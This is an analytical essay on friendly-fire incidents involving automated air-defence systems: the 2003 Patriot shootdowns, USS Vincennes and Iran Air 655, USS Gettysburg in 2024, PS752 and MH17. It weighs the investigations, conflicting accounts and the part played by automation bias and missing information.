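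The disagreement about the radar track is harder to settle. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the physicist Theodore Postol observed that two of the interceptors had turned sharply to reach the jets, which were flying far from the paths of the targets the crews thought they were shooting at. That supports Hawley's version, in which the interceptor flew towards empty sky and found the F/A-18 there. Postol blamed a fault in how the missiles lock on to targets. If false tracks appeared close to real aircraft, investigators could also have described the same event in line with either account.

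Hawley is the main source for the detail of the standby order. Trench Art reports that, after the F/A-18 was lost, commanders barred crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic modes. This fits Hawley's account well, because it suggests that batteries were still using such a mode on 2 April.

The Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch, because it thought there was enough evidence to stop it. Hawley considered a reprimand unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them. Central Command's account supports him on this point, because if two batteries and the command post all believed that a missile was heading for American troops, aborting the interceptor would have seemed reckless. However, the board saw classified evidence that outsiders cannot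 assess.

### The Army Research Laboratory's assessment

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air-defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to make operators vigilant at the right time. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

A team from the laboratory spent the summer and autumn reading the boards' documents, interviewing knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss in Texas, and watching Patriot crews train and operate. It briefed Vane in October. Hawley explains that Vane wanted to know how the branch had reached a point where the incidents were almost inevitable, rather than have them dissected again. The assessment is therefore a case study of how the Army designed Patriot and prepared its crews. It started from Vane's assumption that the causes went back years, and it did not compare the units involved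 with units that had avoided such mistakes.

The figure that prompted the request was two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements.

share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft = 2 ÷ 11 ≈ 18%

share of coalition sorties that Patriot shot down = 2 ÷ 41,000 ≈ 0.005%, or about one in 20,000

Both figures are correct, but a commander deciding whether to believe a missile label needs the first, while a pilot judging the risk of one more flight needs something like the second. The second is only a rough guide, because some sorties never came near a battery and others passed several. The first is also uncertain, because with only eleven engagements the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), a television report, counted three friendly targets in twelve uses, apparently including the incident in which an F-16 attacked a Patriot battery.

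The friendly-fire rate was low per sortie but high per engagement because friendly flights far outnumbered hostile missiles. The Defense Science Board calculated that the ratio was about 4,000 to one, and that Patriot batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

#### Trust

The laboratory's team traced the incidents first to "undisciplined automation", which is close to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse. Designers had paid little attention to which tasks were left to the operators or whether people could perform them. Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the crews' training and procedures did not account for this. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, users went on believing that it would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

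The team thought the crews contributed through automation bias, but the evidence for this is less direct. Nobody measured how often crews would accept a wrong label, and we can't infer it from the combat record. Crews acted on two false missile tracks and nine true ones. They would have had the same record whether they approved everything or checked carefully but had too little information to spot the two errors.

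Other investigators saw the same attitude. The RAF board and the Defense Science Board both found that crews learned to trust the system, and the Defense Science Board called the operating protocol "largely automatic". Their agreement lends the finding some support, but the three inquiries were not fully independent. The RAF and U.S. Army investigators shared information, and Army officers briefed the Defense Science Board.

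Some operators had good reason to be suspicious. Robert Riggs, a reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery, recalls in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* that its screens showed incoming ballistic missiles that did not exist and labelled American aircraft as missiles. But according to *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal U.S. Army information paper, Patriot units in different parts of the theatre did not tell each other about the anomalies they had seen. A crew that had not heard about these anomalies could therefore trust the system too much without being careless.

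#### Drills and turnover

The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and thought the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Hawley adds that units treated air battles much like equipment setup, as a routine to master. Crews who were good at the routines believed they were ready for combat, and so did their commanders, because the evaluations covered only the routines.

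The U.S. Army paper, written within six months of the invasion, supports this conclusion. It warned that focusing on a standard crew qualification limited units' ability to carry out their missions. It also reported that soldiers had minimal general knowledge of Patriot's initial settings and how these affect the air battle. The settings include the kind of classification criteria the Tornado happened to meet. An operator who did not know how broad those criteria were could hardly have known when to doubt them.

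This may also explain why the Ministry of Defence describes the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, while a British press report in the AI Incident Database describes them as inexperienced. The crew could have met the Army's training standard and still have had little experience.

Crews also had little time to gain experience. The Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at the battery and the battalion post. Hawley, writing in Armed Forces Journal, describes Patriot units as very turbulent, partly because of two wars and partly because of the Army's normal personnel system. Research suggests that people need several years of full-time work just to become competent at such a job, and soldiers seldom stayed in one position that long.

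The team was careful not to blame the crews too much. It attributed their errors to decisions that developers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

### Warnings before the war and recurrences after it

In 1992, while working on another air-defence project, Hawley concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He warned system and training developers but failed to persuade them, and wrote the first, unpublished version of *The Human Side of Automation*. Twelve years later he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A senior warrant officer on the investigating team then told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF [Operation Iraqi Freedom]".

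That is probably too generous. The paper applied existing research on automation to air defence, so it could foresee misplaced trust and slow recovery, but hardly a missing radio or a particular kind of radar interference. The account also comes from Hawley himself, who studied Patriot before it entered service, warned about it, helped to investigate its failures and then wrote their history. He knows things that few outsiders do, but he also has a stake in the conclusion that the incidents were predictable.

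Other sources also describe warnings before 2003. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* reports that Patriots had already fired at false targets in the 1991 Gulf War. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises before it failed to perform well in Iraq, and was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it.

Hawley, himself a human-factors specialist, reviewed old test reports and found that the human-performance problems had begun to appear in tests before the war. The Army's human-factors specialists, in his words, missed "the elephants in the middle of the room." Evaluators usually dismissed the problems as training issues to fix later, and most were never addressed. The Army also assumed that operators would compensate for the known classification errors, but Hawley found that no test had ever checked this.

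After the war the Army wrote new software to correct many of the faults, and a unit trained from autumn 2005 to summer 2006 to test it. The test again produced attacks on friendly aircraft, as well as the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped or wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections. Hawley considered all of these far too frequent. The unit had completed its training events but had not met its performance objectives, so it is unclear how much of the recurrence was due to the software and how much to unready crews. The Army's evaluators concluded that the upgraded system demanded more of operators than the training standard provided. The request to release the software mostly left out the human problems.

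In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley quotes the Pentagon's director of operational testing as saying much the same about a later test. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred when the Army tested new software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced unfamiliar situations. He does not give rates, so the mistakes may have become rarer.

### Radar, links or crews

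Both shootdowns began with an incorrect track. The radar had detected a real object in the Tornado's case, but the software applied criteria that were too broad. Before the F/A-18 was shot down, the radar probably reported something that was not there. The Army command responsible for Patriot in the war acknowledged that interference between the many electronic systems on the battlefield could have contributed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

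In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol suggested that Patriot radars may have interfered with one another. A radar works out an object's distance from the time its pulse takes to return. If two similar radars track the same aircraft in the same operating mode, one may pick up the other's pulse and calculate the wrong distance, creating a "ghost" where there is no object. The software may link the ghost to a real aircraft nearby, and the crew sees a missile. Postol was an outsider and called this a guess, but it would explain both the phantom missiles that Riggs's battery saw and the trouble caused by placing so many batteries close together.

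Postol also argued, in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, that with the Iraqi air force grounded there was "no reason ever to fire at an airplane." That is true, but a rule against firing at aircraft would have saved neither jet, because both crews believed they were firing at missiles. Still, a crew who knew that no Iraqi aircraft were flying had reason to doubt Patriot's classification of the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, because such missiles are usually launched from aircraft.

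A lack of communication links between units was a clear cause of the first shootdown. The Defense Science Board found the same problem throughout the theatre. Commanders assumed that Patriot, radar aircraft and warships were sharing and matching their tracks, but the links and software needed for this did not exist, and a battery could be "very much alone."

The second shootdown complicates this explanation. Two batteries and the command post were in contact, and by Central Command's account each one's reports made the other two more certain. The batteries used the same kind of radar and the same classification logic, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. If Postol is right about the ghosts, the two radars may have caused each other's errors. Better links between Patriot units would not have helped, because the crews needed a different sort of information, such as a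 track from a radar aircraft or the Navy's knowledge of where its own jets were.

Those involved stressed different causes. Raytheon, which builds Patriot, correctly quoted the Defense Science Board on problems with combat identification and situation awareness that went beyond its own system. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, told MIT Technology Review that Patriot's main weakness was its software, which the board had also criticised.

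The crews were a weak last safeguard against friendly fire. No inquiry described operators firing despite good evidence that a target was friendly. The strongest criticism of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado is that they did not wait, but waiting can be dangerous. The Arms Control Association reports that Iraq's short-range FROG-7 rockets, for example, left roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage them. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. But Patriot units faced only nine threatening missiles in 30 days, so crews usually had time to check more than their doctrine encouraged. The crew that shot down the Tornado would still have had very little to check against, because they had no data link and no Mode 1 codes.

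## Aegis warships: Vincennes in 1988 and Gettysburg in 2024

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its way to Dubai, for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, they had accurate data on their consoles. On 22 December 2024 the crew of another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, trusted equipment that had been failing for weeks and fired at two U.S. Navy F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other.

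Both ships used Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar, computers and the ship's missiles. It tracks many aircraft at once, exchanges tracks with other ships and displays them to a team in the combat information centre. The software changed a great deal in the 36 years between the two incidents, but in both the captain decided to fire.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

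Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry into the loss of Flight 655. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) consists of his findings and his superiors' comments. Aegis had recorded the radar track, the IFF replies and most of the buttons that operators pressed, so Fogarty could compare the data with what the crew remembered. The tapes did not record the displays of the captain, Will Rogers, and his two closest advisers, so nobody can establish which tracks they looked at.

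When the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery had been firing at Iranian gunboats for four minutes. Bandar Abbas was a civilian and military airfield, and Iran had moved F-14s there eight days earlier. U.S. intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. The table compares the recorded data with the crew's actions, with times in Greenwich time and distances in nautical miles.

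| Time | Recorded range and altitude | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, 900 feet | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | An officer tells headquarters that Vincennes will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; another calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
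| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports of falling altitude begin at about 15 miles |
| 06:54:05 | 12 miles, about 12,400 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

Standing orders required crews to give the first label to every track that originated in Iran, so it did not distinguish this aircraft from any other coming from there. Airliners were due to leave Bandar Abbas at six different times that day, whereas the F-14s had been flying about one patrol a day. Those figures alone made an airliner more likely. But the crews' experience of challenging aircraft by radio suggested a military aircraft. In the month before the incident, American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were commercial.

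A sailor checked the airline schedule but did not find the flight. In *The Fog of War*, the Navy historian Cox (2018) attributes this to the darkness in the combat information centre, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's 27-minute delay.

### The transponder reading

Civil and military aircraft both use IFF Mode 3, which carries a code assigned by air traffic control, but only military aircraft use Mode 2. Flight 655 transmitted Mode 3, code 6760, from take-off until the missiles hit, and the aircraft's manufacturer had never delivered an Airbus with Mode 2. Yet the identification supervisor on Vincennes reported a Mode 2 reply with code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

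Fogarty traced the report to a separate IFF display at the supervisor's console, which showed replies from a small area called the range gate. When the supervisor selected the airliner's track, the gate was placed over the airliner's position, then close to the runway. The gate did not follow the aircraft, and the supervisor left it there for almost 90 seconds, by which time the airliner was several miles away. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have answered the query. In that case, the supervisor would have seen a genuine reply and attributed it to the wrong aircraft.

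This is the most plausible explanation, but it is unproven because nobody found the aircraft that sent the signal. The tapes do show that Aegis never matched a Mode 2 reply to the airliner. The crew had IFF replies that the software had matched to tracks, but they acted on information from a separate display, where the operator had to do the matching.

Some of the crew had a chance to notice the difference. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped maintain the air picture, queried the aircraft again after the Mode 2 report and received only Mode 3. Iranian military aircraft also used Mode 3, so the aircraft could still have been an F-14, but the main reason for thinking so was gone. He remained convinced that it was an F-14. Several of the crew also believed that the ship's signals-intelligence team had independently reported an F-14, although the operator there denied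 it.

### The altitude reports

The same coordinator was the main source of the reports that the aircraft was descending. He later said he had used every pause on an internal voice circuit to keep reminding the officers about the aircraft during the gun battle. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, observed that the coordinator's console would have shown the aircraft climbing steadily.

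In successive radio warnings to the climbing aircraft, the crew gave its altitude as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, matching the Aegis data. The operators who read out these altitudes were in the same room as the people who came to believe that the aircraft was diving.

Fogarty thought the coordinator might have called out only the range, which his listeners took for altitude, or might have confused the two numbers himself. The figures fit such a mix-up well. An aircraft that closes from 12 miles to 9 appears to fall from 12,000 feet to 9,000 if miles are heard as thousands of feet. That is 1,000 feet per mile, the rate of descent that Crist attributed to the coordinator's reports. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away.

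A Navy psychiatrist and a Navy physiologist offered a different but compatible explanation, which they called "scenario fulfillment". People who are sure of what is happening may unconsciously distort new information to fit that belief. This may well explain why nobody questioned a reported descent that matched the idea of an attack. The evidence is indirect, though, because the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed and were interpreting an error that Fogarty already knew about.

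Rogers received the reports through the officer he had chosen as his main adviser on air defence. Crist thought this officer could have seen that the aircraft was climbing by glancing at the console in front of him. The officer later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with those people before and considered them reliable.

He was also busy, because Rogers had changed the ship's usual organisation so that he managed the air battle while reporting to headquarters by radio on both the air and surface battles. The officer who would normally have coordinated air defence became little more than a console operator. That officer was inexperienced and repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons while a colleague asked the system more than 20 times to assign a radar to guide the missiles. Crist concluded that the reorganisation had removed a second check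 on the operators' reports.

The crew of Vincennes later remembered the aircraft's behaviour as even more threatening. They reported that it had been at 7,800 feet and descending, but Fogarty found that one operator who remembered this figure had seen the altitude of the wreckage 33 seconds after the missile hit. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had meanwhile told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Investigators might have had little reason to doubt the crew without the tapes.

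### The reassigned track number

Another explanation for the false descent involves how the software handled track numbers. Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft as 4131. Aegis correctly matched the two tracks to one aircraft and switched to the number from Sides. About three minutes later, 4474 reappeared on the network, now assigned to a friendly jet more than 100 miles to the south-east.

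Cox writes that Rogers asked about the aircraft by its old number, and that the crew told him 4474 was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the friendly jet. If the exchange took place, the crew gave Rogers correct data about the wrong aircraft rather than inventing a descent.

Fogarty's timeline contains some evidence for such a mix-up. An operator on Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when its speed was 448 knots. Several of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at about 445 or 450 knots, whereas Aegis recorded about 380. But track 4474 left the system 40 seconds after the operator selected it, before the altitude reports reaching Rogers first became wrong, which Fogarty put at about 06:53:45. A few operators remembered an earlier descent, so the confusion could have started before then.

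Fogarty concluded that no "track crossover problem" had occurred, because two aircraft never shared the number 4131, but someone may still have asked about 4474. The reassigned number may have contributed to the error, but the range explanation is better supported because it accounts for both the timing and the rate of the supposed descent.

### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

Aegis did not identify Flight 655 as civilian. Crowe pointed out that the Navy had never advertised the system as able to recognise types of aircraft. Two descriptions of the aircraft's signals could suggest that Aegis did identify it and the crew ignored the result. Cox calls the Mode 3 signal "civilian", and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* says that the aircraft was transmitting the unique code of a commercial airliner.

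The software also did not identify the airliner as hostile. Fogarty's report describes one rule for automatically labelling tracks as "assumed enemy", and it applied only to aircraft flying faster than 1,150 knots, about three times the airliner's speed. An operator gave the airliner that label under the standing orders, and another operator later tagged the track as an F-14.

Aegis held data from which the crew could have inferred that the aircraft was probably an airliner. The plane was climbing steadily at an ordinary speed for an Airbus, inside a civilian air corridor, and sending only a Mode 3 code. That code was useful only to someone who knew which codes airlines used. American ships in the Gulf had no official list of airline codes and relied on notes that other crews had passed on.

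At least one operator aboard Sides recognised a code in the 6700 series and inferred that the aircraft was a commercial flight. Two of the crew remembered discussing this, and one said they had reported it to the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not recall hearing it. The captain, David Carlson, separately decided that the aircraft was no threat, because it was climbing, was emitting no fighter radar signals and would not pass close to his ship. Cox says that Carlson judged it to be an airliner, but in the U.S. Naval Institute study Carlson says that he still thought it was an F-14, and learned of his operators' conclusion only after the missiles had hit.

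Sides is a useful but imperfect comparison. Its crew had nearly the same data as the crew of Vincennes, but they were not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was heading towards Vincennes rather than towards them.

Investigators disagreed about whether better use of the data would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis. Crowe thought the errors were probably not decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 report, the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile", and it was still approaching and not answering warnings. An attacker could also have used Mode 3 and flown in a civilian corridor to disguise itself.

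Crowe's argument is weaker on altitude. Rogers had already held fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no signals from an F-14's radar, so he was still weighing the evidence. The false reports of a descent came in the last 20 to 30 seconds before his decision, and Crist thought they might have been pivotal. Rogers testified that altitude was only one of many factors. The false reports probably made him more likely to fire, but no one can know whether accurate reports would have stopped him.

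### Gettysburg in the Red Sea

Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of a group of ships led by the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. On the evening of 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, the carrier's jets attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. The Houthis, an armed movement that had been firing drones and missiles at ships, responded sooner than the Navy expected. At about 11.25 p.m., already 22 December in the Red Sea, Gettysburg fired an SM-2 missile at an F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier. The jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit. About a minute later, Gettysburg fired another SM-2 at a second F/A-18. The missile missed by one or two aircraft lengths.

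The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025, with many names and conclusions blacked out. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation's findings at length. Gettysburg's crew misidentified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. IFF should have helped prevent this, as should Link 16, a datalink through which ships and aircraft share their positions and tracks.

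Both the IFF system and Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks. The IFF system sometimes displayed old replies, failed to show replies in the encrypted Mode 5, or did not match replies to the tracks that the ship shared with others. Link 16 dropped out repeatedly. On the night of the shooting, it was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., according to Air Force Times. It had returned more than two hours before the shooting, but investigators still listed a fault in how it reported friendly positions.

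The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had taken over in the combat information centre as the jets were returning, and that nobody had told them the IFF system was not working. On their screens the jets appeared as unknown contacts. The investigators said the team had an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were both working.

The radar picture was also incomplete. Because Gettysburg's helicopter was landing, the crew had to reduce the coverage of the ship's main radar until shortly before they fired the missiles, so they may have had only a short history of the jets' movements from their own radar. An E-2D radar aircraft overhead could have filled some of the gap, but its radar was having problems.

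The crew also lacked information that sensors could not have supplied. Gettysburg had not taken part in planning the attack on Yemen, and the carrier's air-defence briefing had not reached every unit involved. When commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, Gettysburg's captain was surprised enough to call his superiors. Some radio messages about returning aircraft went unanswered, and people on Gettysburg came to believe all friendly aircraft had landed.

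The ship's crew had had little chance to learn how the carrier and its aircraft worked. The ship had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. An official from the group told investigators that they had never really been able to learn from their joint training because they had to complete one item and move straight to the next.

### What silence means when IFF is broken

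Belief that IFF was working made a missing reply seem like stronger evidence that a contact was hostile. In an invented example, ten friendly jets are in the air for every hostile missile. If IFF works and 99% of the jets answer, an average of 0.1 friendly jets will be silent for every missile, which never answers.

chance that a silent track is hostile = silent missiles ÷ all silent tracks = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1) ≈ 91%

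If IFF has failed completely, all ten jets are silent as well.

chance that a silent track is hostile = 1 ÷ (1 + 10) ≈ 9%

A blank IFF reading is strong evidence of a missile if the system is working, but no evidence if it has failed. A crew that does not know about the fault will treat the blank as strong evidence. If they also believe that all ten jets have landed, they will think the track is almost certainly hostile. The two false beliefs reinforced each other on Gettysburg. With a working IFF system, the crew would probably have seen that some jets were still flying, and with an accurate count of the jets, they would have discovered the IFF fault.

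The investigators found several pieces of data that should have shown the jets to be friendly. The group's legal officer was among the first in the group to notice a problem, after seeing friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Even so, the officer in charge of the group's watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The crew of Gettysburg had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

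### Does "automation bias" describe either case?

The Vincennes crew lost situation awareness mainly by trusting one another. Automation bias, which would have meant relying too heavily on Aegis, describes the case poorly because Rogers's adviser did not look at what Aegis was showing. The identification supervisor did place too much weight on a reading from a machine, but the reading was probably genuine. He was mistaken about where the equipment was receiving signals from, which resembles mode confusion. Algorithm aversion does not fit either, since nobody rejected the recorded altitude out of distrust for the computer.

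The display design made this easier. The large screens that Rogers and his advisers shared could show an aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its altitude. To tell whether it was climbing, someone had to read a number on a smaller display, remember it and compare it with a later one. Crowe recommended showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, and the incident led to years of research on better displays.

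A clearer case of deference to a machine occurred on Sides. Carlson read the data correctly, but when he heard that Vincennes intended to fire, he thought of its Aegis system and intelligence team, concluded, "He must know something I don't know," and did not challenge the decision. He was partly deferring to people, though, and he could not see that they were disregarding the system whose reputation had impressed him.

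Automation bias describes the Gettysburg case better than the Vincennes case. The Gettysburg's crew made an error of omission by relying on IFF and Link 16 to show which aircraft were friendly. Several crew members knew that IFF had failed often, so they had some reason to check. But the term suggests a general tendency to trust machines, and the watch team may just have lacked information that the previous shift had. Even someone without that tendency would treat a missing IFF reply as a warning if nobody had told them that the receiver was broken.

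"Unknown" was an accurate label for an aircraft the system could not identify. The mistake was to classify the jets as missiles. The published accounts do not make clear how much the software contributed to this mistake. If the software classified the jets as missiles and the crew accepted this, the case would be much like the Tornado case. If people made the classification themselves, the main failures were that the system left out evidence and the crew assumed the evidence was complete.

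On Vincennes, an officer who gave more weight to the computer and less to his colleagues might have saved the airliner. On Gettysburg, the same habit could have made things worse, because the computer's picture was incomplete. Telling crews to trust automation more, or less, would therefore have helped on only one of the ships. Both crews needed to know which readings were reliable at that moment. Bode and Watts similarly argue that meaningful human control requires operators to understand how a system reaches its results and what its weaknesses are, as well as what is happening around them.

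Their wider argument, that automation has turned air-defence operators from active controllers into passive supervisors, fits Vincennes less well. Its crew were busy querying transponders, broadcasting warnings, looking up schedules and struggling with weapon controls, and this work interfered with checking the most important number.

### The Navy's verdicts

Official explanations of both incidents focused on people. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported in 1988 that leaked findings blamed the operators of Vincennes, not Aegis. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) listed too little joint training, the Gettysburg crew's failure to challenge mistakes forcefully, and poor cohesion across the strike group, but its summary of the case omitted the faults in IFF and Link 16.

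That omission is misleading. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected Aegis ships generally, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives. There was a better case that Aegis was not at fault on Vincennes, because Fogarty found that it had worked as designed and recorded accurate data. But under that design, the range gate did not follow its target and the shared screens did not show altitude, and Fogarty recommended changes to both.

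Fogarty considered the crew of Vincennes adequately trained, although their hurried deployment had made them miss two exercises meant to prepare ships for the Gulf. He recommended that future training include simulated airliners close to hostile aircraft. The Gettysburg investigators, by contrast, treated the lack of practice with the carrier as a cause. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who approved their report, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from faulty equipment and an unprepared group.

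The two captains received opposite judgements. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted "in a prudent manner" given the information he used and the time he had. Crist censured one officer, but US Department of Defense papers show that the Secretary of Defense ordered the censure withdrawn. Nobody else faced discipline. The Gettysburg investigators found that Captain Justin Hodges's decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent", but accepted that some decisions that led to it were beyond his control. The Navy had already relieved him of command in January 2025. The Navy says it has since held others accountable, but it has not published the details.

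Fogarty and his superiors judged Rogers mainly by what his crew told him, whereas the Gettysburg investigators judged Hodges by the "totality of information available" to him, including faults that he could have understood and allowed for. By that standard Rogers would have been much harder to clear, because the correct altitude was on a console beside him.

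## Other shootdowns, idle defences and the limits of case evidence

Crews on Aegis ships work in large teams and receive tracks from other ships. The crews that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (MH17) over eastern Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 (PS752) near Tehran in 2020 each operated a single missile vehicle, and probably knew little beyond what their own radar showed. The two shootdowns killed 474 people. In both cases, the evidence that the crew lacked outside information is much stronger than the evidence that automation misled them.

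### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

At about 2 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two air bases in Iraq that American and allied forces were using. Iran expected a counterattack and positioned mobile air-defence units around Tehran, but it kept the city's airspace open. Four hours later, one of these units shot down a Boeing 737 that had just left the international airport, killing all 176 people aboard. The weapon was a Tor-M1, a short-range Russian system that carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle.

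Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) lists the four errors that Iran's accident investigators eventually reported: the vehicle's direction system was misaligned by 105 degrees, a message to the coordination centre failed, the operator mistook the airliner for a hostile target, and he fired without approval. According to the defence publisher Janes, the crew had moved the vehicle and failed to realign it with north.

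The misalignment rotated everything on the operator's screen clockwise by 105 degrees. An aircraft flying north-west at 307 degrees would have appeared to be flying north-east at 52 degrees. The airport was to the south-east, but the airliner seemed to approach from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. Experts consulted by the Canadian team thought the operator may have fixated on that direction and neglected signs that the aircraft was an airliner taking off.

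Bode and Watts cite an expert who thought the aircraft's speed, altitude and position in a civilian corridor should have identified it. But the misaligned display would also have shown the aircraft outside its corridor, so only the speed and altitude would have looked right.

General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the responsible force, said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. Units had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles that night. Security cameras recorded the two missile launches about 30 seconds apart, so the ten seconds can cover only part of the engagement. Janes reports that the crew tried to alert the coordination centre within 30 seconds of detecting the aircraft, but the centre apparently never received the message. The centre might have noticed the error, because it had cleared the flight for take-off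 four minutes earlier.

Canada and Iran agree on much of this, but not on how long the vehicle had been operating or who else was at fault.

| | Iran | Government of Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 105 degrees | Likely, and consistent with the system's specifications |
| Vehicle's status after it moved at 4.54 a.m. | On standby until five minutes before the airliner took off | Probably operating from the start |
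| Failed message | Overloaded network or jamming | Overload plausible, no evidence of jamming |
| Permission to fire | None | Very unlikely |
| Main failure | The operator's errors | Also the decisions of commanders and civil authorities |

The vehicle's status matters because four other airliners took off on similar paths between 4.54 and PS752's departure at 6.12. If the vehicle was operating, each of them probably also seemed to come from Iraq. Under the procedure Iran described, the operator would have asked the centre about each one. The centre would then have prevented up to four mistaken attacks without anyone correcting the misalignment that made them likely. If the vehicle was on standby, PS752 may have been the first departure the crew saw from that position. Iran gave no evidence that the vehicle was on standby.

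It is also unclear whether the vehicle's crew received civilian flight data. A joint civil and military centre had the data for PS752, but the Government of Canada found nothing in Iran's report to show that the data reached the crew or their immediate commanders.

Iran has also not established whether the Tor was in automatic or manual mode. In automatic mode, it targets every object that its IFF does not recognise as friendly. Bode and Watts think it was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to have classified it as one. If so, the operator identified the target himself, using a direction that was wrong because of his own crew's mistake, rather than accepting a wrong label from the machine.

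Neither Iran nor Canada was a neutral investigator. Iran's investigators treated the military's actions as outside their scope, although a military unit had fired the missiles. Canada had lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents and was preparing to demand reparations. Its team also used classified intelligence, which outsiders cannot check. Still, the team accepted the parts of Iran's account that it could not contradict, and found no evidence that the attack was premeditated.

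### Malaysia Airlines Flight 17

Investigators know which weapon destroyed MH17 on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people aboard, but they know very little about what the crew that fired it saw. The Dutch Safety Board's *Buk surface-to-air missile system caused MH17 crash* identifies the warhead as a type launched by the Buk, a Russian-made medium-range system. The board calculated a launch area of 320 square kilometres, but finding the exact launch site was outside its remit, according to the BBC's *MH17 report*.

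A Buk battery normally has a radar vehicle, a command vehicle and one or more launchers. According to Bode and Watts, the launcher that fired at MH17 was operating alone in a field in territory held by pro-Russian separatists. One expert they quote thought the crew would have known little more than that a target was flying at 33,000 feet. The launcher could query aircraft with IFF, but the crew could not have told from the lack of a friendly reply whether the target was an airliner or a Ukrainian military aircraft.

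The crew also had reason to expect military aircraft. About 16 had been shot down in eastern Ukraine in the preceding weeks, and some experts think the crew mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian transport plane. Yet Ukraine left the airspace open at the airliner's altitude, and the Dutch Safety Board found that no party had adequately identified the risk to civil aviation.

Bode and Watts acknowledge that the level of human control is uncertain. Much of their evidence on this point comes from press interviews with experts within days of the crash, and it conflicts. One expert said the process was automatic after launch, while another thought the launcher might have been in an automatic or semi-automatic mode before it. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence for their part in deploying the missile and acquitted a fourth. None of the four was charged as a member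 of the crew. Investigators said in 2023 that they lacked the evidence to prosecute further suspects.

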